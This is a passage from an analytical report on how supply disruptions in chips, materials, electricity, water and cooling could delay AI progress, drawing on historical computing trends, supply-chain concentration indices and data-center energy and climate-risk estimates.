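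Kurzweil answers this kind of criticism by arguing that transistors are the wrong thing to count. Computing power per dollar grew through five successive technologies, of which the integrated circuit is only the fifth, so the trend does not depend on any version of Moore's law. This is a good answer for the years after 1945, where Nordhaus's data support it, but not for the four decades before, where the two men disagree by a factor of hundreds. The growth rate is still disputed. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* defends a consistent trend from 1900 through 2023 against analyses that find a doubling every two to three years.

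The rate matters here because a delay can only be measured against the progress that would have happened otherwise. Even in the good years after 1945 that baseline moved around. These are the growth rates from Nordhaus's 2007 regression, converted from logarithmic to ordinary percentages:

| Period | Yearly growth in computing power per dollar |
|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 57% |
| 1955–1965 | 53% |
| 1965–1975 | 44% |
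| 1975–1985 | 24% |
| 1985–1995 | 110% |
| 1995–2006 | 84% |

Nordhaus left open why growth slowed further in the decade after 1975. Two oil crises, one before that decade and one during it, could have contributed, but growth had begun to slow before the first, and the further drop falls just short of the usual test of statistical significance. If growth had stayed at 44% a year, computing in 1985 would have cost about a quarter as much. That difference amounts to a four-year delay, but takes up only about a third of one tick on Jurvetson's chart.

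Shorter interruptions are even harder to see. If computing improves by 55% a year, a two-year halt leaves it behind its trend by a factor of 2.4 (1.55 × 1.55). On a logarithmic axis spanning twelve powers of ten, that is 3% of the height, or 6 millimetres on a chart 20 centimetres tall. Individual machines typically lie a factor of 3.5 above or below the line that Nordhaus fitted in 2002, which is about 9 millimetres on the same chart. A two-year standstill would therefore be indistinguishable from the ordinary differences between good and bad machines. A year without new AI chips might cause a delay of only four to twelve months, which no chart of this kind could rule out.

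### The 1930s in the productivity figures

Productivity statistics are a better guide to the Depression than the handful of calculators on record. Field (2003) used these statistics in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* to conclude that 1929 to 1941 was the most technologically progressive period of its length in American economic history.

Alexander Field's measure is multifactor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital together. Its growth is

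growth of output − (labour's share × growth of labour + capital's share × growth of capital)

Productivity growth here means the growth in output that extra work and equipment cannot explain, and economists credit most of it to better technology and organisation. Because productivity also rises and falls with the business cycle, Field compares years in which the economy was near a peak. The economist John Kendrick had compared 1929 with 1937, when 14.3% of the workforce was unemployed, and found slower growth than in the 1920s. Field used Kendrick's data but extended the comparison to 1941. He found that productivity in the private economy outside farming grew by 2.02% a year in 1919–1929, 2.31% in 1929–1941 and 1.29% in 1941–1948. *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (Field, 2026) puts the figure for 1929–1941 at almost 3%.

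American industrial research grew during the Depression. Industry employed 6,274 people in research and development in 1927, 10,918 in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940. DuPont's chemists invented nylon, factories finished the switch from overhead shafts to electric motors, and governments built roads and dams. The amounts of labour and capital in the private sector hardly grew, so for twelve years the economy found better ways to use what it had. This gives some support to the idea that AI methods could keep improving through a shortage of new chips. However, the research workforce more than quadrupled over the period, and DuPont's chemists, unlike AI researchers, did not depend on equipment that grew several-fold every year.

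Robert Gordon, another economist, disputes the ranking. He assumed that firms kept old buildings and machines in service for longer during the lean years, which raises the estimate of capital in use and lowers productivity growth. He estimates that productivity grew slightly faster in 1950–1964, at 1.13% a year, than in 1928–1950, at 1.05%. Field objects that worn-out equipment does less work. Neither economist's figures are evidence that the Depression stopped technical progress.

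Field gives the war much less credit for productivity growth. By the end of 1941 the United States had spent only 2.5% of its eventual military outlay for 1941 to 1945, so wartime production can't explain the gains up to that point. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) finds that manufacturing productivity then fell by 5.1% a year between 1941 and 1945. Factories had to make goods they had never made before, and much of what they learned became useless when the orders stopped. Japan's conquests in Southeast Asia cut off 97% of America's rubber supply. Firms hoarded scarce parts, which made the shortages worse. In *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, Rockoff calls the argument persuasive, though surprising to people who grew up with stories of production miracles.

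The same war thus gave computing its biggest push and made manufacturing less efficient. Both were possible because the computers of the 1940s were a few experimental machines, which a government could pay for while its factories struggled. AI needs new designs too, but it also needs millions of chips, and for making them the wartime factories are the closer parallel.

### When one workshop could set the record

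The record-setting machines of that period were cheap and came from many kinds of builders. Zuse built the Z3 for about $6,500, and Atanasoff and Berry spent about $7,000, at the prices of the time. Their competitors included universities, a telephone company, makers of office equipment and government codebreakers, working with gears, relays or vacuum tubes. When one project failed, another could take the lead with a different technology, often using parts that the telephone and radio industries already made in bulk. The loss of the Z3 was a disaster for Zuse but had little effect on computing elsewhere.

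A small team with a new idea could not replace one of today's few leading-edge fabs. But the industry is far richer than in 1940, and its customers would pay a great deal to get a damaged plant running again. The long-run series do not show whether that money could make up the lost time, because they contain no case in which a war or disaster destroyed the main source of the world's best computers.

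## Audits of who makes AI chips and from what

Whether the industry could replace a lost fab depends on who else can make the same thing. Akimitsu, using figures as of July 2026, compared the steps of the AI supply chain on one scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge mergers. It is the sum of the squared market shares in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

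A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. A firm with 90% of a market adds 8,100. If one rival has the other 10%, the total is 8,200, and if ten rivals have 1% each, it is 8,110, so the small firms hardly affect the score. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, about 1.2 for a score of 8,100. American authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, roughly the score of five or six equal firms.

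By this measure, the AI companies that attract most of the debate about monopoly are the least concentrated part of the supply chain. Frontier model use scores about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410, while several steps in chipmaking and mineral refining score above 8,000.

The index measures exposure but not how long a disruption would last. A market's score is the same whether the threat is a fire that closes the main packaging plants for a month or a war that closes them for 20 months. By the formula used earlier, the fire would cause a delay of about ten days and the war about seven months, if each completely stopped the supply of new AI chips while algorithms kept improving.

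A high score also doesn't mean that labs would notice a loss quickly. The Dutch company ASML makes every extreme-ultraviolet printing machine, which gives a score of 10,000, but if ASML stopped production, fabs would keep working with the machines they own. *The AI economy runs on helium* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Qatar supplies roughly 30% of the world's high-purity helium. That share adds only 900 points to an index of countries, but a fab that ran out of helium would have to stop.

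### From design software to finished accelerators

Akimitsu's figures for the main steps are these, with no index where only a combined or national share was available:

| Step | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet printing machines | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |
| All chipmaking equipment | 70% (five firms) | – |
| Silicon wafers | 90% (five firms) | – |
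| Leading-edge logic chips | 92% (Taiwan) | – |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| AI accelerators | 86% (one firm) | – |

Many of these figures are analysts' estimates rather than audited counts. Akimitsu regards even the steps without a concentration index as near-chokepoints, which seems too strong for wafers. If the five wafer makers were equal in size, their index would be 1,620, below the American threshold for a highly concentrated market.

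Design software and printing machines matter mainly for future chips. A designer that lost its software would struggle with its next product, but fabs could keep making the chips it had already designed. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates advanced chipmaking, does not plan to adopt ASML's newest type of printing machine until 2030, according to a report on its October 2026 earnings call (张, *台积电法说会*). Losing ASML would first affect fabs under construction, then working fabs as they ran out of spare parts.

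The 92% for Taiwan comes from a 2021 report, which predates TSMC's production in Arizona. Newer figures give shares by company rather than by country. TSMC had 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) gives Samsung 5.9% and the Chinese firm SMIC 5.4%. Those three shares alone give an index of 5,320, and the remaining firms, all smaller than SMIC, would add fewer than 90 points.

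This market includes simple chips for cars and household goods, so TSMC's share of it understates the company's position in advanced chips. In its results for the same quarter, TSMC (2026) attributed 66% of its wafer revenue to 5-nanometre and newer processes, which comes to roughly $25 billion. (The nanometre figures are names for manufacturing generations, and smaller numbers are newer.) Samsung's contract business and SMIC together earned a little over $6 billion from all their processes. Even if all of that had come from 5-nanometre and newer chips, TSMC would have about 80% of the market for them. The calculation leaves out chips that companies such as Intel and Samsung make for themselves.

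There is also little spare capacity. 蘇 (2026), in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, reports that AI processors kept TSMC's 5-, 4- and 3-nanometre lines full during that quarter. A full fab can still change what it makes, so AI companies could try to buy production time from phone makers, but they could not count on finding idle machines elsewhere.

Suppliers' shares of high-bandwidth memory revenue have changed since Akimitsu's data. South Korea's SK hynix had 50% in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (EconoTimes, 2026). The shares give an index of about 3,900 and add up to 101%, presumably because of rounding. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports that Bernstein, an investment firm, estimates from Korean export statistics that Samsung overtook SK hynix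 in the third quarter.

권 also describes a problem with data signals in SK hynix's newest memory, which delayed approval by customers while Samsung was already shipping a competing product. A second supplier should be a buffer against problems like this, but it would be much less use in a war or an earthquake in South Korea, because both firms are Korean. Their combined share of revenue rose from 79% in the first quarter to 83% in the second. The index fell from about 4,250 to 3,900 when measured by firm, but rose from about 6,700 to 7,200 when measured by home country. Akimitsu finds a similar gap among developers of frontier models, whose index is near 500 by firm and above 5,000 by country.

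Rich buyers can also outbid others for a larger share of today's memory, but higher spending has done little to increase total output. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) reports figures from the research firm Counterpoint for DRAM, which includes high-bandwidth memory. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost $200 billion, nearly five times as high as a year earlier, but shipments measured in bits grew by only about 4%. The main new memory fabs will not start production until 2028.

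TSMC has the fewest competitors in packaging. The 90% share is for CoWoS, TSMC's own process, so the figure depends on which rival processes count as equivalent. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, argued on the October call that no other company can yet mass-produce packages as large as TSMC's. TSMC's packages cover five times the area that a printing machine can expose at once. Wei has an interest in saying so, but customers who design around such a large package would struggle to switch to a supplier of smaller ones.

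Nvidia's 86% share of AI accelerators would alone give an index of about 7,400. But a natural disaster threatens Nvidia's own work much less than TSMC's, because Nvidia has other companies make its chips, and designs and engineers are easier to move than a fab. Having more designers would also give less protection than the index implies, because Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are all major TSMC customers, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (2026). If each had a third of the market, the accelerator index would fall to 3,333, but all three would still depend on TSMC.

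### The gases, metals and minerals

Fabs use helium to cool wafers during etching, to carry other gases and to find leaks. Radioactive decay produces it underground over millions of years, and gas companies collect it as a by-product of natural gas. Lichtenberg, drawing on the credit-rating agency Moody's, reports that no substitute would work on an industrial scale. Fabs can recycle helium from some uses, but almost none of what they use to find leaks.

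Liquid helium lasts only about 45 days in its shipping containers because heat seeps in and boils it off. This makes long detours at sea expensive, but companies can store helium for much longer underground as a gas. Air Liquide's cavern in Germany can store close to a year of the company's needs. Another supplier, Linde, opened a cavern in Texas in 2025 that can hold more than 85 million cubic metres.

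World helium supply was about 184 million cubic metres in 2025, and demand was about 170 million. Without Qatar's 30% share, supply would fall short by about 41 million cubic metres a year. If the Texas cavern were full, it could cover that shortfall for two years, provided Linde could liquefy and deliver the gas fast enough. Individual chipmakers hold smaller reserves. Samsung and SK hynix began 2026 with enough helium to last until at least June. After an attack stopped Qatar's production in March, they paid extra for American helium.

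Neon makes up most of the gas in the lasers of deep-ultraviolet printing machines. These machines are older than the extreme-ultraviolet type, but even leading-edge chips need them for many of their layers. Neon comes from air, and the cheapest place to collect it is a steelworks that already separates large amounts of oxygen from air. Before Russia's 2022 invasion, Ukraine's steel industry supplied about half of chipmakers' neon. Neon has no substitute in these lasers. But it keeps for years in ordinary cylinders, and because it doesn't react with anything, a fab can clean and reuse it. Lichtenberg notes that the 2022 shortage led chipmakers to invest in recycling neon.

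Chip factories use bromine in the form of hydrogen bromide, a gas that etches fine patterns into silicon with little damage to the thin oxide layers underneath. Israel and Jordan extract bromine from the Dead Sea, and the United States and China extract it from underground brine. Bromine keeps for a long time in dry, sealed containers, but its toxicity and corrosiveness discourage large stocks. Chlorine gases can replace hydrogen bromide in some steps, usually with less precision, and engineers would have to adjust and retest the process. Stocks of raw bromine would be useless to chipmakers if the plants that turn it into chip-grade gas had closed.

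Gallium has the highest index score of any mineral in Akimitsu's audit, at 9,804, because China produces about 99% of it. AI relies on gallium less directly than a reader might infer from that score, because the main circuits of an accelerator are silicon. Manufacturers use gallium compounds mostly in power electronics and in the lasers that carry data between servers. Germanium, a by-product of zinc refining, goes into optical fibre and, in small amounts, into advanced transistors. China began to restrict exports of both metals in 2023.

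Gallium keeps for years, and the world produced only 909 tonnes of it in 2025, about 150 cubic metres, so a small warehouse could hold a year's supply. No other material replaces gallium in its main uses, and recyclers recover it only from factory scrap, but new sources are easier to find. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains traces of gallium, and Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina while recovering almost none of the gallium. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times today's production. The difficulty is commercial, because cheaper Chinese metal could drive out a new producer, as it did producers in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan.

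Rare earths would take longer to replace. Fabs polish wafers with cerium compounds and protect etching chambers with yttrium coatings, and the motors in their machines contain rare-earth magnets. China mines 69% of the world's supply and processes 90%. Rare earths keep well in storage, and magnets in working machines last for years, so an interruption would mostly delay new equipment. But ferrite magnets, the usual alternative, are about a tenth as strong, and recyclers collect less than 5% of old magnets. When prices rise, manufacturers tend to use less rare-earth material rather than switch to a substitute. The US Department of Energy estimates that doubling the price would cut the heavy rare-earth content of certain magnets by about 43%.

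Tungsten, which forms some of the tiny connections inside a chip, has the same weakness, because its substitutes reduce the amount needed but don't eliminate it. China mines 79% of the world's tungsten. A new mine typically starts producing at least a decade after the deposit is discovered.

Wafer makers melt silicon in crucibles made of high-purity quartz, because impurities in a crucible would get into the silicon crystal. The quartz does not become part of the chip, but crucibles wear out quickly, so wafer makers need a steady supply. Most of the quartz that is pure enough comes from mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, which a hurricane hit in 2024. The sand and the crucibles can be stored indefinitely. Synthetic quartz can replace mined quartz at a higher price, and crucible makers can save the purest sand for the inner lining.

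These materials differ much more in how long they keep and how easily a fab can reuse them than in how concentrated their production is. For gallium, the worst case in the audit, a modest stockpile would last for years. Helium has far more varied suppliers, but it needs caverns for storage and continuous deliveries.

### Low prices and hidden suppliers

Materials are such a small part of a chip's cost that chipmakers should be among the last buyers to go without in a shortage, as long as anyone is selling. If a gas accounts for 0.1% of the cost and its price rises tenfold, the chip costs 0.9% more. TSMC kept 67.7% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 after paying the direct costs of production, so it could absorb much larger increases. A hospital that needs helium for its scanners has less room to raise its bid.

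Low prices also make stockpiles affordable, but a company has to know which materials to store. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study of chemicals in semiconductor workplaces, which found that a third of the products contained at least one ingredient the maker kept secret. The study concerned workers' health, but the same secrecy limits an audit of supplies. A fab that buys a coating from two equal competitors would record a supplier concentration index of 5,000. If both competitors bought a secret ingredient from the same plant, the index for that ingredient would be 10,000, and the second contract would not protect the fab if that plant shut down.

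An audit can also overstate a risk. China produces 87% of the world's silicon metal, but chips use only a small part of it, and most goes into aluminium alloys, silicones and solar panels. If Chinese supply stopped, chipmakers could outbid those users for the metal that other countries make, as long as specialised plants could still purify it.

### New fabs outside Taiwan

Stockpiles of gas and metal do not help if the fab itself is lost. TSMC announced in 2020 that it would build in the United States, and its first Arizona fab reached volume production in late 2024. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the fab now contributes to profits, after years of doubts about the cost of building abroad. In December 2026 the company broke ground on a fifth fab in Arizona. *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (Evertiq, 2026) describes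 plans for advanced packaging there and for processes as new as A14, which is more advanced than 2-nanometre.

TSMC normally stops adding capacity for a process once it reaches its target. It has made an exception for 3-nanometre chips because of demand from AI, according to TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026), and plans to make them in Japan as well as Arizona. TrendForce reported earlier that the first Japanese fab, at Kumamoto, makes specialty chips rather than accelerators. Work on a fab in Dresden had begun by October 2025, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. It will use older processes to make chips for cars and industry, so it could not replace a lost source of accelerators.

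| TSMC fab | Process | State of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first | 4 nm | Volume production since late 2024 |
| Arizona, second | 3 nm | Machines going in; production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Arizona, third | 2 nm or newer | First machines due in September 2027 |
| Arizona, fourth | 2 nm or newer | Site preparation under way in July 2026 |
| Arizona, fifth | 2 nm or newer | Groundbreaking in December 2026 |
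| Kumamoto, first | Specialty | Volume production since late 2024 |
| Kumamoto, second | 3 nm | Under construction; production due in 2028 |
| Dresden | Older processes | Under construction |

The first Arizona fab took more than four years to go from announcement to volume production. The second is scheduled to produce its first output about nine months after its machines arrive. A company that lost its main site and started a new one would therefore wait years for production to resume, but a finished building with machines on order could start producing within about a year.

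TSMC's Arizona fab supplies Apple with 100 million chips in a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). A phone chip covers about 100 square millimetres and the main chip of a large accelerator about 800. The same area of silicon would make at most about 12 million accelerator chips, and fewer after defects, which ruin large chips more often than small ones. The world's stock of AI compute is equivalent to about 20 million H100s, each with one chip of that size. The estimate is crude, and too high if many of Apple's chips are small ones for watches. Still, one fab of this size could make a substantial part of the logic chips that AI needs if it made them instead of phone chips.

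Those chips would still need memory and packaging. If plants outside Taiwan could make half of the world's accelerator chips but package only a tenth, losing Taiwan would cut the supply of finished accelerators by nine tenths. The packaging plants planned in Arizona therefore matter as much as the fabs beside them, though they have attracted less attention.

TSMC is expanding faster in Taiwan than abroad. 张 reports that the company has nearly 25 projects under way and expects to build 13 plants in Taiwan over the next few years, for advanced chips and packaging, and five or six in other countries. About 70% of the new plants would be in Taiwan. The Taiwanese plants include another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, due to start production in the first half of 2028. TSMC is also assessing sites in Texas. It was already earning revenue from 2-nanometre chips in mid-2026, more than a year before Arizona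 is due to make its first 3-nanometre chips. Chip production outside Taiwan will grow a great deal by 2028, but on these plans Taiwan will still have most of TSMC's newest capacity.

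## Measurements of the electricity, water and cooling that AI needs

An accelerator needs electricity and cooling throughout its working life. Chip factories also need both, along with large amounts of very clean water.

### How much electricity AI uses

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. A terawatt-hour is roughly what 100,000 American homes use in a year. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centers will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity.

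Most data-center electricity does not go to AI. In *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the IEA (2026) expects data centers built around accelerators to use about 465 TWh in 2030, a little more than three times the 2025 figure. That implies around 150 TWh in 2025, just under a third of the data-center total and about half a percent of all electricity. But electricity use at these AI-focused sites grew by 50% in 2025.

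These figures are estimates because many operators do not publish their consumption. The IEA worked out the electricity use of Amazon's cloud business from its water figures. It estimates total electricity use by multiplying the number of servers that manufacturers ship by the power each one draws.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory uses a similar method for the United States. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimate that American data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, and will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8%, with a full range of 521 to 843 TWh for 2030. The 2030 estimate depends most on the assumption about how hard servers work when they answer everyday requests. If they run at 30% of their capability instead of 20%, and draw more power while idle, the estimate rises by a fifth.

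The two forecasts do not fit together well. The American figure is 46% of the IEA's world total for 2024 but 68% for 2030. Part of the gap may arise because Smith and colleagues start from the equipment that companies plan to buy and do not model a lack of grid power, while the IEA allows for bottlenecks.

Some AI data centers now draw as much power as a city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, at 1,037 megawatts (MW) in November. Colossus 2 is next at 946 MW. San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The data center figures cover only the computing hardware, and cooling and other overhead add 20% to 40% at peak. About 80% of Epoch AI's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two is uncertain. Microsoft plans to reach 2,263 MW at a site in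 Wisconsin in 2028.

### Why power takes years to arrive

A company that wants to connect a large data center applies to the grid operator. The operator studies whether its lines and power stations can carry the extra load safely, and lists the upgrades needed for the connection. The IEA reports that the whole process can take five to ten years in many places.

Speculative requests lengthen the queue for grid connections. In Texas, requests to connect large electricity users, about three quarters of them data centers, rose from 63 gigawatts (GW) in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026. The state's record demand is 85 GW. Developers will never build many of these projects, but the grid operator still has to study them. American grid operators also handle requests in order of arrival, so an urgent project can wait behind a less important one, as Works in Progress explains.

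The upgrades need transformers, which change the voltage between the power lines and the site. If the region also lacks generating capacity, it needs a new power plant, which has to wait in a separate queue and may need a gas turbine from one of a few manufacturers. Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025. The building, the power lines and any turbines on the site also need permits, and how long these take depends on the state or country.

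| Step | Recent waiting time |
|---|---|
| Grid connection for a data center | Up to 5–10 years in many places |
| Transformer | 2–3 years |
| Gas turbine | About 5 years |
| Grid connection for a US power plant | 55 months (median in 2023), up from under 20 in 2005 |
| Permits | No standard time |

Some of these waits overlap, since a developer can order a transformer while the grid operator is still studying the request. But a cloud company can buy chips and put up a building much faster than a utility can strengthen a grid. The energy analyst Rob Gramlich called this a "mismatch in timing" in an interview with Fortune (2026). Utilities move slowly because a mistake in one part of an interconnected grid can cut off customers far away.

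### Slow growth and sudden loss

All these delays exist without any crisis, and AI's growth rates so far already include their effect. A ten-year queue in Texas is therefore not evidence that a war or a heatwave would slow AI down. To judge sensitivity, we need to know how much more delay a disruption would add.

The effect of a disruption depends on which input is scarcest when it happens. A month without new chips has little effect if chips are already in storage waiting for powered buildings, as does a delayed power line if powered buildings are waiting for chips. Experts disagree about which case applies. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the binding constraint on American computing. The IEA says that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory began to limit the production of AI servers in late 2025, and cites estimates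 that there is enough memory for at most 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. Both could be true, since memory makers supply the whole world and power grids are local.

Suppose that AI data centers received no additional electricity for one year. Their total compute would still grow, because owners could replace old chips with new ones, and the leading AI chips have been gaining 30% to 40% a year in computing per watt. If compute grew 1.35-fold instead of the usual 2.5-fold, it would end the year lower than normal by a factor of 1.85. By the formula used earlier, with algorithms still improving sixfold, this would delay progress by a little under three months, compared with about four months for a year without new chips.

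Losing electricity that data centers already have would be worse, because accelerators can't run any research without power. An equipment shortage that only slows growth in normal times can also turn a short disruption into a long one. If a flood destroys a large transformer and the utility has no spare, replacing it takes as long as getting one for a new site.

### What a doubled power price would cost

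A crisis can also raise the price of electricity without interrupting the supply. How much that matters depends on electricity's share of the cost of running an accelerator.

Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Colossus 2 will cost $58.0 billion when complete. It will have 1,531 MW of computing hardware, equivalent to 1.824 million H100s, or 839 watts per H100-equivalent. Smith and colleagues assume that accelerators last five years and that training keeps them 80% busy. We assume that they draw 80% of their full power on average, that cooling and other overhead add 40%, and that electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. We have to assume a price because large buyers' contracts are usually private.

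| Per H100-equivalent | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the site's cost | $58.0 billion ÷ 1.824 million | $31,800 |
| Capital cost per year | $31,800 ÷ 5 | $6,360 |
| Average power, with overhead | 839 W × 0.8 × 1.4 | 940 W |
| Electricity per year | 0.94 kW × 8,760 hours | 8,230 kWh |
| Electricity cost per year | 8,230 kWh × $0.08 | $660 |
| Total cost per year | $6,360 + $660 | $7,020 |

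Electricity is 9.4% of the total, so doubling its price would raise the yearly cost by 9.4%, from $7,020 to $7,680. Even a fivefold price would add only 38%. The IEA puts the cost of the most advanced AI data centers somewhat higher, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, which lowers electricity's share to between 7% and 9%. Including interest, repairs and salaries would lower the share further, but buildings outlast chips, and spreading their cost over more years would raise it. At a site that paid 16 cents per kilowatt-hour from the start, electricity would be about 17% of the total.

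Operators that already own their accelerators would care even less about the price of electricity. The $6,360 is spent whether or not the machine runs, so switching it off for an hour saves less than 8 cents of electricity and wastes 73 cents of capital. Running it makes sense as long as customers pay more than the electricity costs. A blackout wastes that capital too, so it is much worse than a price rise, and operators pay for backup batteries and generators to avoid it.

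### How heat, drought and storms stop machines

Almost all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat. According to the IEA, by 2027 a rack of AI servers, the size of a large refrigerator, could need as much power at peak as 65 households and give off as much heat as 30 gas boilers. If the cooling fails, the servers must slow down or shut off within minutes.

Hot weather makes data centers harder to cool just when the rest of the region is running its air conditioners. Many data centers evaporate water for cooling, which uses less electricity than cooling with air alone. In a drought they can switch to dry cooling if they have the equipment, but then they need more power, and many power plants use water too. *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026) points out that dry cooling can therefore move water use from the data center to a power plant in an area where water is scarcer. *Data center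 cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid* (2026) argues that yearly averages can mislead because this trade-off changes with the seasons.

The worst case is a hot, dry spell. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) describes how data centers tend to need the most cooling when rivers are low, the grid is strained and household demand for water is high. It finds that the effect of drought varies by river, from almost nothing on large dammed rivers to a hundredfold or more in desert streams that rise and fall quickly. National totals don't show these local differences. Data centers will account for only about 1% of American public water withdrawals in 2030, but one large site can be a major customer of a small water utility.

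Storms and floods can damage a data center or cut the power lines, roads and data cables it depends on. Batteries and generators cover short power cuts. Labs regularly save copies of a model during training, so if training stops suddenly, they usually lose the work done since the last copy, plus the time the machines stay off.

A chip fab loses more from a short interruption. Each wafer goes through hundreds of steps over months, and a brief dip in voltage can ruin the wafers being processed. Engineers then have to clean and recalibrate the machines before production restarts. Fabs also need tightly controlled temperature and humidity, so a cooling failure can also stop production. Freezes, droughts and earthquakes have interrupted chip production.

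### Projected climate risk to data centers

*2026 Global Analysis of Planned Data Centres for Physical Climate Risk* (2026) is the most detailed projection for new sites. XDI, an Australian-founded company that sells climate risk analysis, modeled 2,595 planned data centers and 11 hazards, including floods, storm surges, forest fires and landslides. It calculated the expected yearly damage to each building as a share of its rebuilding cost and classed sites at 1% or more as high risk. Because detailed plans are rarely public, XDI ran the model twice, with a weaker and a stronger standard design.

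With the weaker design, 154 sites, or 6%, were already at high risk in 2026. The stronger design removed most of the danger in many places, but not everywhere:

| Place | Planned sites | High risk, weaker design | High risk, stronger design |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,562 | 4% | 1% |
| South Korea | 27 | 22% | 7% |
| Japan | 55 | 9% | 5% |
| France | 38 | 26% | 18% |
| Southeast Asia | 45 | 20% | 11% |

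The American figures matter most for frontier AI, because most of the largest sites are in the United States. A few places stand out, such as Oklahoma, where five of the eight planned sites were at high risk, mainly from forest fires. XDI projects that the average risk of damage in the United States will rise by 86% by 2100 under a scenario with very high emissions, but most of today's accelerators will be scrapped within a decade.

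The 1% threshold leaves out the servers, which cost much more than the building around them, so it understates the financial loss from a flood. It also leaves out heat, which XDI measures separately because heat usually stops machines without destroying them. At least three quarters of the planned sites in Brazil, India, Mexico, Indonesia and Spain were at high risk of interruption from heat. However, a site needs little downtime to count as high risk, because XDI compares failures with an industry standard that permits at most 1.6 hours of downtime a year. Missing that standard is serious for a bank, but losing ten hours of training a year would hardly affect an AI lab.

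XDI also estimated how much working time data centers lose when weather disrupts the power, water, transport, suppliers and regional economy they depend on. For 138 existing and planned sites in Europe, including these risks raised the expected loss tenfold, to nearly 2% of the year, or about a week. If every AI data center in the world lost 2% of its working time, the delay would be about three days by the formula used earlier. XDI expects the loss to triple by the end of the century, which would raise the delay to around eight days. The calculation assumes that disruptions happen at different times in different places, which is reasonable for storms but less so for a heatwave across half a continent.

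Other estimates support this. XDI's 2025 study assessed more than 8,600 data centers for eight hazards and rated 6.25% of them high risk, rising only to 7.13% later this century, according to Sustainability Online's *Climate change poses a growing risk to data centre infrastructure*. The World Economic Forum's *The $3.3 trillion climate question* (2025) projects that heat, drought and other hazards will add $81 billion a year to the costs of the world's data centers by 2035. By comparison, the largest cloud companies and their newer rivals have announced capital spending of $715 billion for 2026.

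Losing one giant site would be a larger shock than any of these averages. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s in 2026, about 7% of a world stock of 20 million. By the same formula, permanently destroying it would set world progress back by about ten days. The lab using it would suffer much more, especially if it lost a large training run and could not rent replacement computing capacity.

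### Water for chip factories

Chip factories rinse wafers repeatedly in ultra-pure water because a trace of dirt can spoil a circuit. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, cites an estimate that the chipmaker TSMC took in 105 billion litres of water in 2022 and discharged 71 billion litres as wastewater. The rest, about a third, mostly evaporated in cooling. The study estimates that chip factories worldwide take in 450 billion litres a year, but this figure is rough because it was calculated by multiplying a European figure by ten.

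TSMC takes in almost 290 million litres of water a day. Replacing that would take more than 14,000 daily deliveries by tanker trucks carrying 20,000 litres each, so trucks can only cover part of a shortfall. Recycling is a better buffer. A fab that raises the share of water it reuses from 80% to 90% halves its need for fresh water. But the last few percent are the hardest to recycle, since some of the wastewater contains acids and other chemicals that are difficult to remove.

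Chip production that moves to another region may still face drought. *Not All Water Consumption Is Equal* (2025) weighted the water consumption of Intel's American fabs by projected local water scarcity over several decades. The Arizona fabs had by far the highest weighted impact, although they consumed less water than Intel's other sites. The study measures the burden that a fab places on its region, but the same scarcity also threatens the fab. So although TSMC's Arizona fabs give some protection against an earthquake or a war in Taiwan, they bring a greater risk from drought. Because Taiwan and Arizona depend on different weather, a drought is unlikely to stop production in both at once.

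### Taiwan's gas

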